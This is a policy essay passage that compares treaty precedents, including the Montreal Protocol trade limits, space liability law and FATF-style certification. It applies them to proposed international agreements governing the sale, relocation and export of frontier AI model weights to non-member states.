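*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state that couldn't join an AI agreement for political reasons could accept AI inspections on similar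 terms.

### Ozone-depleting gases and limits on trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Its current trade rules are in *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme. Members had to ban imports of the first group of gases from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Later clauses extended the bans to other gases.

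The treaty's original text, published by UNEP and in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), applied the export ban only to certain developing countries. Other members could still export to non-members, but those exports affected their consumption limits. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported none and sold 20 to a non-member would count as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 80, so the sale would use up part of its own allowance.

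That rule would make no sense for weights, because A gives up nothing by making another copy. It could work for computing power. If members had limits on computing, whatever they rented to non-members could count against those limits.

The Montreal Protocol controls exports of technology to non-members much less strictly than exports of gases. Members only have to "discourage" exports of the technology for making the gases, although they must not subsidise or insure such exports. Model weights are closer to that technology than to the gases themselves, so a treaty that copied Article 4 without changing this clause would leave the main problem, the export of weights to non-members, to each member's discretion.

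Two other clauses in Article 4 would also work well in an AI agreement. The first lets members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted the required data. The second treats a country that has joined the Protocol as a non-member for any gas whose controls it hasn't accepted. Under a clause like the second, a state that refused new rules for a more capable class of model could lose access to those models' weights but keep its other access.

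Supporters of such bans want to prevent free riding, in which a country stays out, avoids the burden of the rules and still benefits from them. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* uses this argument to recommend trade bans in a treaty on plastics. Every UN member state eventually joined the ozone treaty. The trade limits probably helped, but so did affordable substitutes and money for poorer countries, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

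The Protocol also had the advantage of regulating physical goods. Trade in the gases requires import and export licences, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. A customs officer can open a container and test its contents, but model weights can cross a border without passing through customs.

### Satellites and continuing liability

Space law instead keeps the original state liable. The 1972 Liability Convention defines a "launching state" as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. That state must pay for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong, and for damage in space if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. If there are several launching states, the victim's country can claim the full amount from any of them.

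Selling a satellite in orbit doesn't change which states are liable for it. A buyer's country that took no part in the launch doesn't become a launching state through the purchase, and the original launching state can't transfer its liability. It can only arrange for someone else to reimburse it. Some countries, including the UK, require the operators they license to reimburse them.

The best-known claim followed the crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union had not sold the satellite, so the case didn't test what happens when one country is liable for a satellite whose operator is from another.

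Applied to AI, the rule would make A's home state pay for serious harm from the model even after a sale to B. Its government would then have a strong reason to refuse a careless buyer, and victims could claim from a state that had accepted the rules. Nobody would need to count copies of the model, but somebody would have to show that A's model caused the harm. Investigators could identify the satellite Cosmos 954 from its orbit and debris, but they might never learn which model helped a criminal write a piece of malware.

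A government could reasonably object to unlimited liability for a model it can no longer switch off. The agreement could cap the amount, or end the liability once B's home state joined and accepted responsibility. Without either limit, governments might refuse every foreign sale, including safe ones.

### What the AI proposals provide

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its regulation of AI met international standards. The proposal is modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short.

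The pressure to comply would come from trade. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and ban exports of AI inputs to them. Imposing both bans could be a condition of certification. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the organisation and that the loss of trade would encourage others to join.

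The proposal gives specialised chips as an example of an AI input. If the members also counted weights as an input, A could not sell them to B in an uncertified country. The import ban would be particularly useful against relocation, because A would lose its customers in every certified country by moving to an uncertified one, even if it took the weights with it. The ban would have less effect on a buyer that exports nothing, such as a defence ministry. The proposal also excludes AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so it would need a rule on whether a civilian model is still covered after an army buys it.

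Enforcing the import ban could be difficult. The Montreal Protocol's members had until 1994 to decide whether it was feasible to restrict goods made with ozone-depleting gases but not containing them. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but not in a circuit board that a factory cleaned with them. A car designed with help from an uncertified model would raise the same problem.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is instead meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Only members could own or operate the relevant chips, and anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

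Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, and sales to non-members refused. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, because the buyer might later withdraw. Non-members could still rent chips inside member states under monitoring, although the commentary suggests members could cut off cloud rental and access to models if necessary.

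The draft has no rule on selling weights. It accepts that people will keep using models whose weights are already public, but limits further training of them to 10^23 operations. A buyer in a non-member state would have made no promise to respect that limit.

Controlling chips would still make A's weights less useful to B. The 16 H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so A's 2,000-gigabyte file wouldn't fit. A version compressed to 8 bits per weight would fit, at 1,000 gigabytes, though B could probably serve only a small number of users at once. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. B would have to own them already, smuggle them in or buy them from another non-member, but a determined buyer might manage that.

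If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the draft allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities, even in non-member states. They would need credible evidence of an attempt to build or deploy superintelligence, and running A's existing model without a filter would probably not qualify. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't joined it, so members would have to rely on the general right of self-defence. Many governments would deny that this right covers an attack on a data centre that hasn't harmed anyone.

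Scher and colleagues propose that a withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. They admit that enforcing this is difficult, since UN sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing permission to use them.

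### A sale of developer A to a non-member buyer

Suppose B, in a non-member state, offers $600 million for A's weights, and the best qualified buyer in a member state offers $420 million. A's owners would make $180 million more by selling to B, and A's home state would tax the gain. The other members would share the risk but get none of the money. Any transfer to a buyer in a non-member state should therefore need the consent of an international body as well as the national regulator, just as the draft requires a joint decision on chip-making equipment.

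The table compares four rules, assuming that A's home state is a member when the process begins.

| Rule | Sale of weights | Purchase of A's parent | Relocation of A | Withdrawal of A's home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on transfers to non-members | Makes the sale unlawful | Applies only if the weights leave | Applies if A takes the weights | Stops new transfers to that state but leaves it with A's weights |
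| Written promises from the receiving state | Can cover storage, inspection and resale | Useful if the weights may leave later | Can cover A's new site | Useful only if the promises outlast membership |
| Continuing liability for the home state | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies only if the agreement says that it survives withdrawal |
| Limits on chips | Make the weights harder to run | Little effect while A stays | Make it harder for A to rebuild its service | Other members can stop supplying chips |

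The safest answer to B's offer would be for A to sell access to the model on its servers in a member state, rather than the model file. B would probably pay less for this, because A's government could cut off the access. The agreement could guarantee non-member customers 90 days' notice before a cutoff, except in an emergency, which would make access worth more to them.

If B insisted on having the weights, its government could ask for treatment like Taiwan's. The government would accept inspections, require B to meet A's conditions, and allow no resale without consent. Inspectors would need to approve B's site before the weights arrived. If the government later broke these commitments, the members' main remedy would be to stop selling it chips.

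B might try to avoid all this by setting up a subsidiary in a member state. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* urges countries to refuse subsidiaries and branches of Iranian financial institutions. Members of an AI agreement could likewise refuse a licence to any company whose ultimate parent is in a non-member state. That would be excessive for most buyers. A lighter version would allow the subsidiary but keep the weights and the people with access to them under the member state's control.

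A should have to get the members' consent before moving its weights, safety staff or headquarters to a non-member state, even if its owners stay the same. If the members refused, A's managers could still leave, but an approved buyer or custodian would take over the weights.

A rule on withdrawal from the agreement has to apply before a member announces that it is leaving, because a government planning to leave could copy the weights first. Members could encrypt stored licensed weights and divide the key among several countries, so that no single government could decrypt them. This would protect models in storage much better than models in use, which normally have to be decrypted.

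### Would a ban push states to build their own models?

A government that can't buy a frontier model has more reason to develop its own, as RUSI argued after the US order against Anthropic. A country that builds its own model also has no obligations under the agreement, whereas a customer of A at least depends on A's filter.

The objection is strongest for countries already close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. They also cite research finding that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, a model like A's, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, would need about 1.1 × 10^25 three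 years later (3 × 10^26 ÷ 3^3). Refusing to sell to B would therefore delay B's government, and the delay would get shorter as training needed less computing.

A delay can still be useful because it gives software companies time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. Most countries also can't build a frontier model quickly, because they would need thousands of chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. China's growing chip industry weakens this control, and non-members might buy chips there if China stayed outside the agreement. The agreement would therefore have little power over non-members unless both the United States and China joined.

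Selling access to buyers in non-member states would reduce their incentive to build their own models. A hospital or bank mostly wants useful answers and may not care where the weights are. An army or intelligence service would care a great deal, and a trade ban is unlikely to change its plans.

### Is it fair to exclude poorer countries?

A country may fail to meet international standards because it has few trained officials, and exclusion would then punish it for being poor. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 places, including Haiti, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. It also lists Kuwait and Monaco, so wealthy countries can fail too. Getting off the list can take years. Bulgaria, an EU member, promised reforms in October 2023, according to FATF, and was still on the list in June 2026. An AI model might go through several generations in that time.

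Poorer countries might also have no say in the standards. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, each with a veto, and could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. The draft offers members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but a country that depends on that access and can't vote on its terms has good reason to fear losing it. Trager and colleagues at least aim to spread the benefits of AI and give affected communities a voice.

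The best precedent is the ozone treaty, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, whose preamble refers to "the needs of developing countries". Its members later acted on this by giving those countries more time to comply and paying many of their costs. Members of an AI agreement could likewise pay for inspectors and secure servers, or let a group of small countries share one regulator. They could also guarantee any country not under sanctions access to models at the price customers in member states pay.

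With those provisions, refusing to send the weights seems defensible. Nepal's hospitals could use A's model without Nepal having to guard the weights, and a theft from a poorly protected server in Nepal would endanger Nepal as well as everyone else. Cutting off access to the model too would be much harder to justify, because A could supervise the hospitals' use from its own servers.
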